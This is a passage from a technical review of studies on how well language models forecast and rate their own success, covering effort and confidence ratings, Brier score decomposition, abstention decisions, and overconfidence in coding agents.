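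For proprietary models on Standard tasks, the best single rating beat confidence by 10.1 points, but gradient boosting on all seven ratings gained only 5.3 points. These results are hard to reconcile, and the researchers do not discuss the discrepancy. Overfitting could explain it. The different baselines could too, because a logistic regression can reverse a confidence rating that ranks answers in the wrong order, which raises an AUROC below 0.5 to above 0.5.

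The larger uncertainty is about cross-validation, because the researchers do not say whether they kept the items of each task in the same fold. They divided the answers into five folds, trained on four, tested on the fifth, and rotated until every fold had served as the test. This prevents a classifier from being tested on answers it learned from, but it can still learn to recognise tasks whose items are spread across folds. Suppose a model tends to give the items of one nearly impossible task an effort of 6, a pleasantness of 7 and a goal rating of 5. If some of those items are in the training folds, a tree can learn that this combination almost always means failure and then predict failure for the remaining items, without any information about the individual answers.

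For other kinds of predictor, such overlap can matter a great deal, though not always. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) tests detectors that use a language model's internal activations to identify false answers to questions about scientists. With a small neural network as the detector, AUROC was 0.765 when all questions about one person stayed on the same side of the train-test split, and 0.904 when the questions were split at random. With another method, the figures were 0.908 and 0.917. The larger difference may have a second cause, since the random version also used a single test set instead of rotating folds. In *Refnd* (2026), which studies peptides (short chains of amino acids) rather than language models, a neural network's large lead over a linear model disappeared once closely related sequences could no longer appear in both training and test data.

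A classifier can memorise far less from seven ratings on a ten-point scale than from thousands of activations, so overlap may affect the rating classifiers less. But these classifiers are also more flexible than a linear one, and flexible methods benefit most from overlap. Holding out whole tasks would settle the question. Until someone does this, the gains of 0.033 to 0.169 are best read as estimates for an operator whose future work consists of the same tasks. They may be too high for predicting failure with no prior information about the task, which is what Bhattacharyya and colleagues set out to do.

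The feature importances, which measure how much a classifier relies on each rating, are consistent with both explanations. Effort ranked first in both tree methods on both sets of tasks, ability came second in all but one case, and confidence was never in the top two. This pattern would appear whether effort identified wrong answers or mainly identified tasks. The low rank of confidence also does not mean that it would predict poorly on its own. Confidence, ability and understanding tend to rise and fall together, so trees can use any of them for the same split, which divides the importance among them.

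Any trained classifier also needs marked answers, which cost an operator money. *Instance-level Performance Prediction for Long-form Generation Tasks* (2025) takes a similar approach to summaries, translations, code and long answers. It feeds stated confidence and the agreement between repeated outputs into a regression, and treats strong prediction from few marked examples as the ideal. The seven-rating classifiers were each trained on roughly 2,500 marked answers per set, but how many they need is unknown. An operator starting with 100 would have good reason to prefer a single rating or a logistic regression with two.

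### Splitting the Brier score

An operator can choose which answers to check first by ranking them, but needs the probability that an answer is wrong to decide whether checking it is worthwhile. The Brier score measures how good such probabilities are by averaging the squared difference between the stated probability of success and the outcome (1 for a success, 0 for a failure), so lower is better.

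The score mixes calibration with discrimination, but simple algebra separates them, as *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) shows step by step. Group the answers by stated probability. Let group k have stated probability p, success rate q and share w of all answers. Its average squared error is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term on the right is the squared gap between the stated and actual rates. The second is the variance of the outcomes within the group. Averaged over all groups, that variance equals the variance of the outcomes overall minus the variance of the groups' success rates. With m for the overall success rate, this gives

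Brier = Σ w(p − q)² − Σ w(q − m)² + m(1 − m)

The three terms are calibration error, resolution and uncertainty. Resolution is high when success rates differ widely between ratings. Uncertainty depends only on how often the model succeeds, so it is the same for every rating of the same answers.

In the invented example, eight answers have a confidence of 9 and a success rate of 62.5%, while two have a confidence of 8 and a success rate of 50%. Reading 9 as 90% and 8 as 80% gives a calibration error of 0.0785, a resolution of 0.0025 and an uncertainty of 0.24. The Brier score is 0.316, worse than the 0.24 from stating 60% for every answer.

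The split is exact only if all answers in a group have the same stated probability. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports discrepancies of 0.003 to 0.006 for stated confidence sorted into ten equal bins. Bhattacharyya and colleagues used bins with roughly equal numbers of answers. These bins can also combine neighbouring ratings, so small differences between their figures mean little.

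### Why an effort rating is not a probability

Some confidence prompts do ask for a probability. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), models answer four-choice questions and state a probability from 0 to 100. The prompt explains that 25 means guessing. The Brier score suits such a prompt because a model gets the best expected score by stating the probability it actually believes.

Effort has no such link to the chance of success. Bhattacharyya and colleagues reverse its scale and rescale each rating so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. If a model uses the whole scale, an effort of 4 then counts as a 67% chance of success, although nothing in the prompt suggests that. They acknowledge that the results are proxies, not true forecasts.

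The stretching can produce odd results. Gemini's self-esteem rating on Standard tasks has a resolution of 0.000 and a calibration error of 0.709, which means that the stretched rating typically missed the actual success rate by about 84 percentage points. This is probably because Gemini gave the same middling number almost every time and hardly ever a lower one, so the stretching turned a rating of about 5 into a forecast of near-certain failure.

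Averaging the published figures for the twelve models gives the following.

| | Calibration error, Standard | Resolution, Standard | Calibration error, Hard | Resolution, Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | 0.018 | 0.022 | 0.042 | 0.046 |
| Ability | 0.034 | 0.015 | 0.175 | 0.027 |
| Confidence | 0.059 | 0.011 | 0.202 | 0.020 |
| Pleasantness | 0.032 | 0.008 | 0.107 | 0.013 |

Effort is best in every column. The researchers also report signed gaps, which are positive when a rating is overconfident.

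| | Effort | Ability | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, Standard | +0.015 | +0.004 | +0.108 |
| GPT, Hard | +0.257 | +0.433 | +0.372 |
| Claude, Standard | −0.169 | −0.084 | −0.025 |
| Claude, Hard | −0.060 | +0.168 | +0.196 |
| Average size over 12 models, Standard | 0.078 | 0.155 | 0.209 |
| Average size over 12 models, Hard | 0.147 | 0.392 | 0.424 |

On Hard tasks, effort is the least overconfident of the three for both models, but for GPT it still overstates success by 26 points. On Standard tasks, Claude's confidence is almost exactly right on average, while its effort rating understates success by 17 points. The larger instruct version of Qwen 3 also has a bigger gap for effort than for confidence on these tasks. The researchers' statement that effort has the lowest expected calibration error across all models can be true only as an average, because for Claude on Standard tasks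 the error for effort must be at least 0.169, and the published figures put the error for confidence below 0.09.

On Standard tasks, larger models have smaller gaps for confidence and ability, close to the gaps for effort. On Hard tasks, confidence remains far too high even for the largest models.

### Calibrated by accident

Pleasantness has a lower calibration error than confidence on both sets, although it barely separates right answers from wrong ones. Bhattacharyya and colleagues explain that models tend to rate pleasantness near the middle of the scale whether or not the answer is correct. A rating that never changes has no resolution, but its calibration error is small if its fixed value is near the success rate. Models rate their confidence near the top of the scale, so its calibration error is high on any set of tasks that they often fail.

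Part of effort's good calibration may come from the same accident. On the nine Hard tasks for which the study lists accuracies, the six main models succeed between 27% and 52% of the time. A rating that always predicted a 50% chance of success would miss GPT's success rate by about 12 points, less than half of GPT's gap for effort. It would come closer than effort for three of the six models and closer than confidence for five. The researchers found that effort ratings span the whole scale, but their average position would make effort look less overconfident than confidence on hard tasks even if the ratings carried no information.

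Conversely, two signals can be equally well calibrated but differ greatly in usefulness. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026), the expected calibration error was 0.036 for stated confidence and 0.043 for agreement between repeated answers, a difference that could be due to chance. But the agreement measure had more than twice the resolution of stated confidence.

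Resolution is better for comparing effort with confidence because stretching or reversing a scale does not change it. It depends only on the success rates of the groups, so it shows how well a rating can predict success once an operator has replaced each value with the success rate found in marked answers. Effort has higher resolution than confidence for all twelve models on Hard tasks and for ten on Standard tasks, although resolution, like AUROC, also increases when a rating separates easy tasks from hard ones. GPT succeeds on roughly 39% of Hard items, which gives an uncertainty of about 0.24. Its resolution is 0.070 for effort and 0.043 for confidence, so after this replacement the Brier score would be about 0.17 with effort and 0.19 with confidence. GPT is one of the two exceptions on Standard tasks, with a resolution of 0.016 for effort, 0.018 for confidence and 0.020 for ability.

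## Ratings given before the task, and decisions to abstain

The models in the last two sections rated their answers after the operator had already paid for the attempt. If a task is long or a mistake can't be undone, the operator would rather know beforehand whether to give it to the model. A model that rates its finished answers accurately may still forecast badly, because it has much less information before it starts.

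### Forecasting without an answer to inspect

Before attempting a task, a model can base its rating only on the question and what it learned in training about how attempts at similar questions tend to turn out. After the attempt, it can also reread its answer and notice problems such as a missing step in a proof or a program that covers only half of the instructions.

It is hard to ensure that a reasoning model gives its rating before doing the task, because it writes out hidden reasoning before it replies. A model asked only for a forecast can solve the whole task in that reasoning and then rate its solution, which makes the forecast an ordinary post-task rating.

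Barkan and colleagues prevented this in their first experiment by giving the reasoning models, which included Claude Opus 4 and GPT 5.1, a budget of zero tokens for hidden reasoning. They tested models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families on the 1,140 Python problems in the BigCodeBench benchmark. Each model received every problem in two separate conversations. In one, it wrote the program. In the other, the researchers told it to predict whether it could solve the problem, without solving it, and warned that a later failure would be "a very costly mistake". The model replied with only a percentage.

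All the models were overconfident, though most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would complete from tasks they would fail. The AUROCs appear only on a graph, so an exact comparison with the post-task figures isn't possible.

They also ordered the models in each family by general capability, using the average score on four benchmarks. Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell with every step up in capability, and AUROC seemed to rise. The Llama and GPT families showed no trend in either. But the Claude models' AUROCs started low, and most were lower than those of several Llama and GPT models. An operator who wants good forecasts therefore can't just pick the most capable model. Anthropic and OpenAI have released much stronger models since this experiment, and it is an open question whether Claude's trend continued.

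Switching off a model's hidden reasoning keeps it from working on the task before it gives its forecast, but the forecast is then of how the model performs without reasoning. Few operators would run a reasoning model that way on difficult code.

### Forecasts compared with hindsight

Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, found that models' estimates of their own scores were better calibrated when made before answering the questions than after. The multiple-choice questions covered physics, chemistry and biology. High school and college questions came from MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, and expert questions came from GPQA, which was written by people who had or were working towards a PhD. In one method, the researchers asked the model to answer ten questions and estimate how many it had got right. In the other, which they call answer-free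 confidence estimation, they showed it ten questions, asked only how many it could answer correctly, and collected its answers separately.

The table gives the expected calibration error of both methods in percentage points, averaged over the nine combinations of subject and level. The last column shows the error that a constant rating of "6 out of 10" would produce.

| | Estimate after answering | Estimate without answering | Always "6 out of 10" |
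|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 24.7 | 14.5 | 14.9 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 38.7 | 13.8 | 17.4 |
| GPT-4o | 17.9 | 13.2 | 18.3 |

Estimating without answering cut the error for all three models, most of all for Claude. (Xu and colleagues credit GPT-4o with a 58% cut relative to a plain prompt that asks one question at a time. Their results for the separate subjects show that the figure belongs to Claude, and that GPT-4o's cut was 43%.)

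The last column makes the improvement look less impressive, because Llama did no better than it would have by giving the same middling estimate every time. Xu and colleagues observe that the estimates from Llama and Claude hardly changed with accuracy, as if each model had a standard level of confidence. They found that GPT-4o's estimates followed accuracy more closely. For Llama at least, leaving out the answers may have done little more than lower that standard level.

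Estimates that respond too weakly to difficulty will be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. Lowering them all reduces the error on hard questions but increases it on easy ones. College biology was easy for Llama and Claude, which both got about 90% right. When they estimated without answering, Llama's error rose from 5.0 points to 17.1 and Claude's from 7.9 to 17.1. GPT-4o similarly went from overconfident to underconfident on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. When it rated each answer after giving it, its average confidence was 87% and its accuracy was 31%. When it estimated in advance, it expected to get 25% right and got 36%.

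Xu and colleagues suggest that producing an answer takes over the model's processing, so it defaults to a typical confidence figure. This fits the idea, mentioned earlier, that confidence follows a model's commitment to its answer, but their experiment doesn't test either explanation. The study also reports no AUROC, so we can't tell from it how well the confidence ratings distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

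The models also gave higher forecasts when the researchers told them to act as experts and lower ones when told to act as laymen, but their accuracy stayed about the same. An operator who opens every prompt with "You are an expert physicist" may therefore get higher forecasts without getting more correct answers.

Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, compared people with chatbots in five studies, covering football results, the drawing game Pictionary and factual questions. They start from a theory that people judge their own performance using cues from the task (such as how hard a certain kind of word is to memorise), from the surrounding conditions, and from the experience of doing the task (such as how easily an answer came to mind). They argue that chatbots almost certainly have the cues from the task but lack those from experience.

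If that is right, attempting a task should improve people's estimates of their own performance more than it improves a chatbot's. In Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, Cash says that people were still a little overconfident after the task, but less than before. The chatbots "tended, if anything, to get more overconfident", even when they had done badly. But a chatbot can at least reread its answer, so a lack of felt experience can't fully explain why its confidence didn't fall.

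According to Barkan and colleagues, the chatbots in Cash's study were generally at least as good as people at predicting which items they would get right, with AUROCs similar to those on the Python problems. Middling AUROCs may therefore be normal for people's forecasts too.

The football study shows that calibration can be good when discrimination is poor. Over ten weeks, 502 Americans predicted the winners of professional games, rated their confidence in each prediction from 50% to 100%, and estimated how many they would get right. ChatGPT did the same once a week for nine weeks, and Google's Bard for ten.

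| | Games predicted correctly | Own estimate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 60.6% | 58.7% |
| ChatGPT | 66.4% | 67.1% |
| Bard | 56.7% | 65.7% |

ChatGPT's estimate was almost exactly right on average, although nine weekly runs are not much evidence. *Quantifying Uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and Christie, 2024), an earlier poster on the same work, reports how well the ratings of single games separated right predictions from wrong ones. The measure is the gamma correlation, which compares pairs as AUROC does but leaves out ties and runs from −1 to 1. Gamma was between 0.05 and 0.24 for both people and chatbots, which corresponds to an AUROC of at most 0.62. Football games are partly luck, which limits how well any rating can separate the two.

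### Ranking questions by expected difficulty

Ezra, Weizman and Azaria (2025), in *The Self-Execution Benchmark*, tested models' forecasts by asking for a ranking instead of a number. They gave each model 250 groups of four MMLU questions and asked it to sort each group from easiest to hardest for itself. To find the true order, they had the model answer every question separately. Questions it got right counted as easier than those it got wrong, and questions with the same outcome were ordered by how many tokens the model used, with fewer tokens counting as easier. The score is the share of pairs in the right order, so guessing scores 50% on average.

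The larger models scored around 70% and the smaller ones around 60%. GPT-4.1 reached 73%. A ranking in the wrong format counted as an error, which lowered the scores of the smaller models in particular.

These percentages mostly measure how well a model predicts which of two answers will be longer, so they aren't comparable to AUROCs for predicting errors. The larger models answered 80% to 88% of the questions correctly, so in roughly 70% to 80% of the pairs both answers were right or both were wrong, and the number of tokens alone determined the order of those pairs. A model could therefore score well with little ability to predict which answers would be wrong.

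Comparing model types is more informative. Four reasoning models averaged 68.3% and their four counterparts without reasoning averaged 68.7%, so the reasoning models apparently gained little from being able to try the questions in their hidden reasoning before ranking them. This result does not show that hidden reasoning is harmless in Barkan's design, where the forecast concerned a single problem and the score depended only on success.

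### Letting the model decline

An operator can let the model decide whether to answer instead of reading its forecast. Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested this with six models on Hard tasks, under six conditions. In the forced condition, the model had to answer everything. In the baseline condition, it could answer or write "ABSTAIN". In three others, it first gave one rating from 1 to 10, for its confidence, its ability or the effort it would need, and then answered or abstained in the same reply. In the last, it gave all three ratings first.

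The pre-task effort question, "how much effort will you need to expend to solve the task correctly?", differed slightly from the post-task version. It comes close to asking for a difficulty rating, which Bhattacharyya and colleagues say they want to avoid.

They report two scores. Selective accuracy is the share of correct answers among the questions that the model chose to answer. Abstaining at random would leave it unchanged on average. The other score treats abstention as a prediction of failure. Precision, P, is the share of declined questions that the model would have got wrong, and recall, R, is the share of its would-be errors that it declined. F1 combines them:

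F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The forced answers show what the model would have got wrong. Selective accuracy is evidently calculated from them too, because a model that declines no questions on a task has exactly the same accuracy on that task in every condition. The gains therefore come from which questions the model chooses to answer, not from better answers after reflection.

The table gives selective accuracy in per cent, with F1 in brackets.

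| | Forced | Baseline | Confidence | Effort | Ability | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 38.5 | 44.8 (0.387) | 45.6 (0.419) | 45.7 (0.425) | 43.5 (0.416) | 45.8 (0.426) |
| Claude | 28.2 | 32.2 (0.323) | 35.2 (0.487) | 39.4 (0.594) | 37.4 (0.560) | 41.5 (0.579) |
| DeepSeek | 38.2 | 44.4 (0.424) | 45.7 (0.468) | 46.9 (0.546) | 46.2 (0.482) | 53.4 (0.479) |
| Gemini | 52.4 | 52.5 (0.037) | 52.8 (0.060) | 53.0 (0.070) | 52.8 (0.050) | 53.2 (0.050) |
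| Qwen 3 30B, reasoning | 27.7 | 29.0 (0.156) | 29.0 (0.179) | 29.4 (0.186) | 29.3 (0.185) | 29.3 (0.184) |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 26.6 | 27.4 (0.126) | 27.8 (0.176) | 27.0 (0.060) | 27.7 (0.154) | 29.3 (0.184) |

Claude benefits most from giving a rating first. Its selective accuracy rises by 7 points over the forced condition after it rates its confidence, and by 11 after it rates effort. Nearly all of GPT's gain comes from the option to abstain, which raises its selective accuracy by 6.3 points without any rating. Rating confidence adds another 0.8 points, and rating effort instead adds only 0.1 more than that. Across the six models, selective accuracy is on average 0.9 points higher after effort ratings than after confidence ratings, and most of that difference is due to Claude.

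Some of the entries for all three ratings appear to be wrong. The study also reports abstention rates and selective accuracies for each task. Averaging these accuracies, weighted by the approximate number of items answered, reproduces Claude's overall figures for confidence and for effort almost exactly, but gives about 37% for all three ratings instead of 41.5%. For DeepSeek it gives about 48% instead of 53.4%. Claude's published F1 is also inconsistent with the 41.5% figure. To raise its accuracy from 28.2% to 41.5%, Claude would have to decline at least 32% of the questions, and its F1 would then be at least 0.61, not 0.579. LLaMA's two figures for all three ratings are identical to Qwen's, and its task results suggest about 28%. With the recalculated figures, Claude does better after rating effort alone than after giving all three ratings, so the claim that joint reflection gives the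 largest gains needs checking.

F1 must also be interpreted carefully when failures are common, because a model can raise it by declining more often. Claude gets 72% of these questions wrong, so it could score 0.84 by declining all of them, far above any F1 in the table. It declined about 26% of the questions after rating confidence and 33% after rating effort. Declining at random at those rates would score about 0.38 and 0.45. Claude did better, scoring 0.487 and 0.594, but more than half of the difference between those two scores comes from declining more often after rating effort.

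### Skipping tasks and skipping questions

Claude could raise its selective accuracy by declining whole types of task that it nearly always fails, or by picking out the questions it would get wrong within a task. The results for each task make it possible to separate the two. If Claude had declined the same number of questions on each task but chosen them at random, its selective accuracy would have been about 31% after rating confidence and 34% after rating effort. About half of its gain over the forced condition, and more than half of effort's lead over confidence, therefore comes from declining more often on the hardest tasks.

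On the mathematics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, Claude got 4.1% right when forced to answer. When it rated its confidence first and could decline, it declined 36% of the questions and got 2.2% of the rest right. When it rated effort instead, it declined 67% and got 3.1% of the rest right. Declining so many was sensible, but Claude couldn't tell which few it would have solved.

Claude did much better on the factual quiz AA-Omniscience. Its accuracy was 21.7% when it had to answer, 43.8% when it could abstain but gave no rating, 44.0% when it rated its confidence first and 50.3% when it rated effort first. Here Claude was picking out questions it would have got wrong. The higher accuracy after rating effort is a little surprising, because post-task effort ratings, pooled over twelve models, predicted failure poorly on factual tasks. Claude may differ from the other models, or thinking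 about effort may change its decision without making the effort rating a good predictor.

An operator whose questions vary widely benefits from both kinds of skipping, but one who runs a single task benefits only from the second kind. For Claude, that benefit ranged from doubled accuracy on the quiz to no improvement on the mathematics.

### Ratings that models do not act on

A model might decline few questions because it can't tell which ones it will fail, or because it can tell and answers them anyway. To find out which, Bhattacharyya and colleagues ignored the model's decisions to answer or decline and sorted the questions by the pre-task ratings alone. They computed the area under the accuracy-coverage curve, as Tian and colleagues had. Random ratings would give an area about equal to the model's forced accuracy.

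| | Forced accuracy | Confidence | Effort | All three, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.385 | 0.591 | 0.575 | 0.616 |
| Claude | 0.282 | 0.517 | 0.490 | 0.509 |
| DeepSeek | 0.382 | 0.574 | 0.569 | 0.620 |
| Gemini | 0.524 | 0.663 | 0.719 | 0.707 |
| Qwen 3 30B, reasoning | 0.277 | 0.584 | 0.534 | 0.610 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 0.266 | 0.385 | 0.436 | 0.503 |

Every rating sorts the questions better than chance. Confidence sorts them better than effort for four of the six models, whereas effort did better in the study's post-task ratings. The average of all three ratings, with effort reverse-scored, sorts them best for four models.

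Qwen's scores look too good, because its pre-task confidence rating reaches 0.584 when a perfect ordering would give about 0.63, yet its post-task confidence predicted failure only weakly on Hard tasks. Many questions share the same rating, so the way the researchers ordered ties could have affected the result. Qwen is also a reasoning model, and if its hidden reasoning was on, it may have attempted the tasks in full before giving its pre-task ratings.

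Gemini is the clearest example of a model that gives an informative rating but does not act on it. Its effort rating has the highest area in the table and is well above its forced accuracy, but Gemini declined only about 2% of the questions after giving it. An operator can instead ignore Gemini's decisions and apply a cut-off to its ratings, but must first mark some answers to choose the cut-off.

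Claude shows the reverse pattern. Its effort rating predicts its failures slightly less well than its confidence rating does, but it makes better decisions about whether to abstain after rating effort than after rating confidence. Being asked for a rating seems to influence the decision in some way that the rating itself doesn't capture.

Rating effort first made LLaMA abstain less often. It declined about 6% of the questions when it only had the option to abstain, 8% after rating confidence and 3% after rating effort, even though its effort ratings were better for sorting than its confidence ratings. The wording may partly explain this. Asking how much effort the model will need to solve the task correctly presupposes that it will succeed, whereas asking about confidence leaves room for failure.

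The prompt also gave the models little reason to decline. It said that answering and abstaining were both valid, but not what a wrong answer would cost. Suppose a right answer is worth g, a wrong one costs c, and abstaining is worth nothing. A model with probability p of being right should then answer whenever

p > c / (g + c)

If errors carry no penalty, the confidence threshold for answering is zero and the model should answer everything, much as Gemini did. If the penalty for an error equals the reward for a right answer, the threshold is 50%. Gemini's reluctance to abstain may therefore reflect the stakes it assumed more than its ability to use its own ratings. Barkan and colleagues stated the stakes in their second experiment, paying a dollar for each success and charging a dollar for each failure. The models' decisions then closely followed their stated probabilities, but those probabilities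 were too high, so the models still accepted tasks that they then failed.

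## Ratings revised with experience and during long tasks

The models in the previous section made their forecasts without knowing how they had done on similar work. An operator can tell a model which of its earlier attempts failed. On a long task, the model also gathers evidence itself, for instance when a program it has just changed crashes. If the model uses this evidence in its ratings, they should predict failure better as the evidence builds up.

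### Nine contracts

Barkan and colleagues tested the effect of past results by having the model act as a software contractor. In each trial, they offered it nine contracts in sequence, each for a BigCodeBench problem. The model stated its probability of success and accepted or declined. It earned a dollar for a correct program and lost a dollar for an incorrect one. Earlier contracts, programs and results stayed in the conversation, but the model never learned how it would have done on a contract it declined. As in the single-step forecasts, the reasoning models had no budget for hidden reasoning.

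The researchers built the contracts from 271 problems that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. Nine places with two kinds of problem allow 2⁹ = 512 sequences, and they used each sequence once, drawing the problems at random. Exactly half of the contracts at every place were therefore solvable, whatever had come before. (GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out later and got slightly adjusted lists.)

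Let s be the share of solvable contracts that a model accepts and f the share of unsolvable ones. Its expected profit per contract, in dollars, is

profit = ½s − ½f

A model that accepts every contract (s = f = 1) earns nothing on average, because its gains and losses cancel. A model that declines every contract also earns nothing. A model with perfect foresight accepts only the contracts it would complete (s = 1, f = 0). It earns a dollar on half of the contracts offered, for an average of $0.50 per contract.

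Most models separated solvable from unsolvable contracts only slightly better at the ninth contract than at the first, and several smaller ones did worse. With 512 contracts at each position, a change in AUROC of less than about six points could be due to chance. Every model remained overconfident, with an average predicted success rate above 50%.

Profits changed much more. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT 4.5 earned considerably more by the ninth contract, mainly because they accepted fewer contracts. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of its contracts by the fifth, although its AUROC did not improve. GPT 4.1 kept accepting nearly as many, and its profit stayed close to zero. Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models, so more capable models did not always do better.

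### Better decisions with the same ranking

A model can earn more by changing its cut-off for accepting contracts, without getting better at telling which ones it would fail. Declining a contract amounts to flagging it as a likely failure, so each cut-off corresponds to a point on the ROC curve. The profit is half the curve's height above the diagonal at that point, while AUROC is the same whichever cut-off the model uses.

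Suppose a model has an AUROC of 0.72, and its ratings for solvable and unsolvable contracts follow normal curves of equal width. With a low cut-off, it might accept 95% of the solvable contracts and 79% of the unsolvable ones, and earn about 8 cents per contract. If it raises the cut-off until it accepts half of all contracts, it accepts 66% of the solvable ones and 34% of the unsolvable ones, and earns 16 cents per contract. Its profit doubles even though it ranks the contracts in the same order. The gain still requires some ability to rank them, because a model that accepted half of its contracts at random would earn nothing.

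Eight past results are probably enough for a model to learn roughly how often it fails, but not what kind of problem it fails on. The prompt also pushed the models towards caution by warning that some contracts were very challenging and that accepting one and failing was a sign of overconfidence. Some of the apparent learning from experience may be models heeding that warning once they have failed.

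To check whether the models acted on their ratings, Barkan and colleagues grouped the decisions by how much the model had earned so far and looked for the probability above which it accepted. A single cut-off in each group reproduced nearly all of the decisions. They then worked out how much the model would have to value each level of wealth for that cut-off to make sense. A model is indifferent at its cut-off p, so if u(w) is the value it places on having w dollars,

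p · u(w + 1) + (1 − p) · u(w − 1) = u(w)

Suppose a model with no earnings accepts a task only when its stated confidence is above 80%. If u is the utility of its earnings in dollars, setting u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1 gives u(−1) = −4, so losing a dollar matters four times as much as gaining one. All the models showed this kind of risk aversion, which the researchers use to explain why a small drop in stated confidence led to a large drop in acceptances.

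This calculation assumes that the model acts on the probability it states. A model that gave a probability of 80% but acted as if the true figure were lower would make the same choices without any aversion to losses. Both explanations have the same practical implication for the operator, since a high cut-off corrects for overconfidence in either case.

### A probability after every tool call

In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues asked models to rate their chance of success repeatedly during long tasks. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real faults reported by users of Python software, of which 499 ran. The model has to find and fix the fault in the project's code, and hidden tests check whether it succeeded. Each model could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command or a script. It estimated the probability that it would eventually succeed after every call,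 and gave a final estimate after submitting its work. The researchers told the models that accurate estimates mattered more than solving the task.

Five of the ten models were from OpenAI and five from Anthropic, with some counted twice because they ran at two reasoning settings. Most models' estimates did not improve as the models became familiar with each task, although the researchers had expected them to. Only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten, became substantially less overconfident, and the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked.

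Final AUROC was significantly higher than at step 1 for only four of the ten models: GPT-4o, GPT 4.1, o1, and GPT 5.1 without hidden reasoning. GPT 5.1 with hidden reasoning was the only OpenAI model that did not improve. Reasoning models generally did no better than the others and sometimes did worse.

The Sonnet models' AUROC rose in the early steps and then fell below its starting value. Their confidence rose quickly on the tasks they would go on to solve and more slowly on the others, which at first separated the two groups. But confidence on the other tasks kept rising, and the gap closed. An operator trying to stop a Sonnet model's failing attempts would therefore have done better to use its early ratings than its late ones. For several Sonnet models, AUROC partly recovered when they reflected on their submitted work.

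These curves compare all tasks at the same step, including those already finished. When a model submitted before its 70th call, the researchers carried its last estimate forward, so the late part of each curve consists partly of estimates from earlier steps.

### When the marks are wrong

OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently. At least 59.4%, or about 82 tasks, had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible. Some tests required a function name that the task description didn't mention, and others checked for features it didn't specify. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

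Suppose that a share a of the marked successes are really failures, and a share b of the marked failures are really successes. If the errors have nothing to do with the ratings, a random pair consists of the right kinds of answer with probability (1 − a)(1 − b), is the wrong way round with probability ab, and otherwise contains two answers of the same kind, where the rating wins half the time. Adding these up gives

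observed AUROC = ½ + (1 − a − b) × (true AUROC − ½)

Faulty marks therefore pull AUROC towards 0.5. *Learning Only from Relevant Keywords and Unlabeled Documents* (2019) uses the same relationship to analyse classifiers trained on unreliable labels. As long as a + b is less than 1, the errors shrink differences between ratings but don't change which rating is better. This agrees with *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019), which found that the best ranking stays the same.

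The same number of wrongly rejected fixes lowers the observed AUROC more for a model that fails fewer tasks. Suppose the tests reject 50 correct fixes from each of two models, both with a true AUROC of 0.75. If the weaker model has 300 marked failures, b is one sixth and its observed AUROC is 0.71. If the stronger model has only 150, b is one third and its observed AUROC is 0.67. Faulty tests could therefore hide an improvement in discrimination among more capable models. They are less likely to explain why the Sonnet models got worse during a task, because each attempt has the same mark at every step.

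However, the errors may well be related to the ratings. A task with a clear description and an unreasonable hidden test will get a high rating and a failing mark, which lowers AUROC by more than the formula implies. OpenAI's audit also found that the models it tested could reproduce some of the original fixes from memory. If a model is confident and correct because it remembers a fix, its AUROC will be higher than on new work.

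A second benchmark, τ-bench, shows the effect of removing bad tasks. It simulates customer service, and earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) compared results on the full set with results on the 26 sound tasks. Predictability, measured by the Brier score, improved for almost every model, and calibration improved the most. This is expected, because a model that solves a task but is marked as failing looks overconfident. But 26 tasks is a small sample, and removing the others also changed the set's difficulty.

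### Coding agents before, during and after the work

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, followed newer models through whole coding tasks. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted 100 tasks chosen at random from SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. A second copy of each model, with its own instructions, estimated the chance that the copy doing the work would succeed.

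Before the attempt, the second copy could read the project's code but not run or change anything. During the attempt, it saw the work so far after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished change, either judging whether it was correct or looking for bugs before giving an estimate. The table gives the AUROC at each point.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
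|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Before | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| At 25% | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| At 50% | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| At 75% | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| After, ordinary review | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| After, hunting for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

All three models predicted the outcome better before the attempt than in an ordinary review after it, although the reviewer had far more information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking change reassures the reviewer. In one case, the model estimated a 45% chance of success before the attempt because it might not know the exact name of a browser setting. After seeing the code, the reviewer raised the estimate to 82%, but the change failed.

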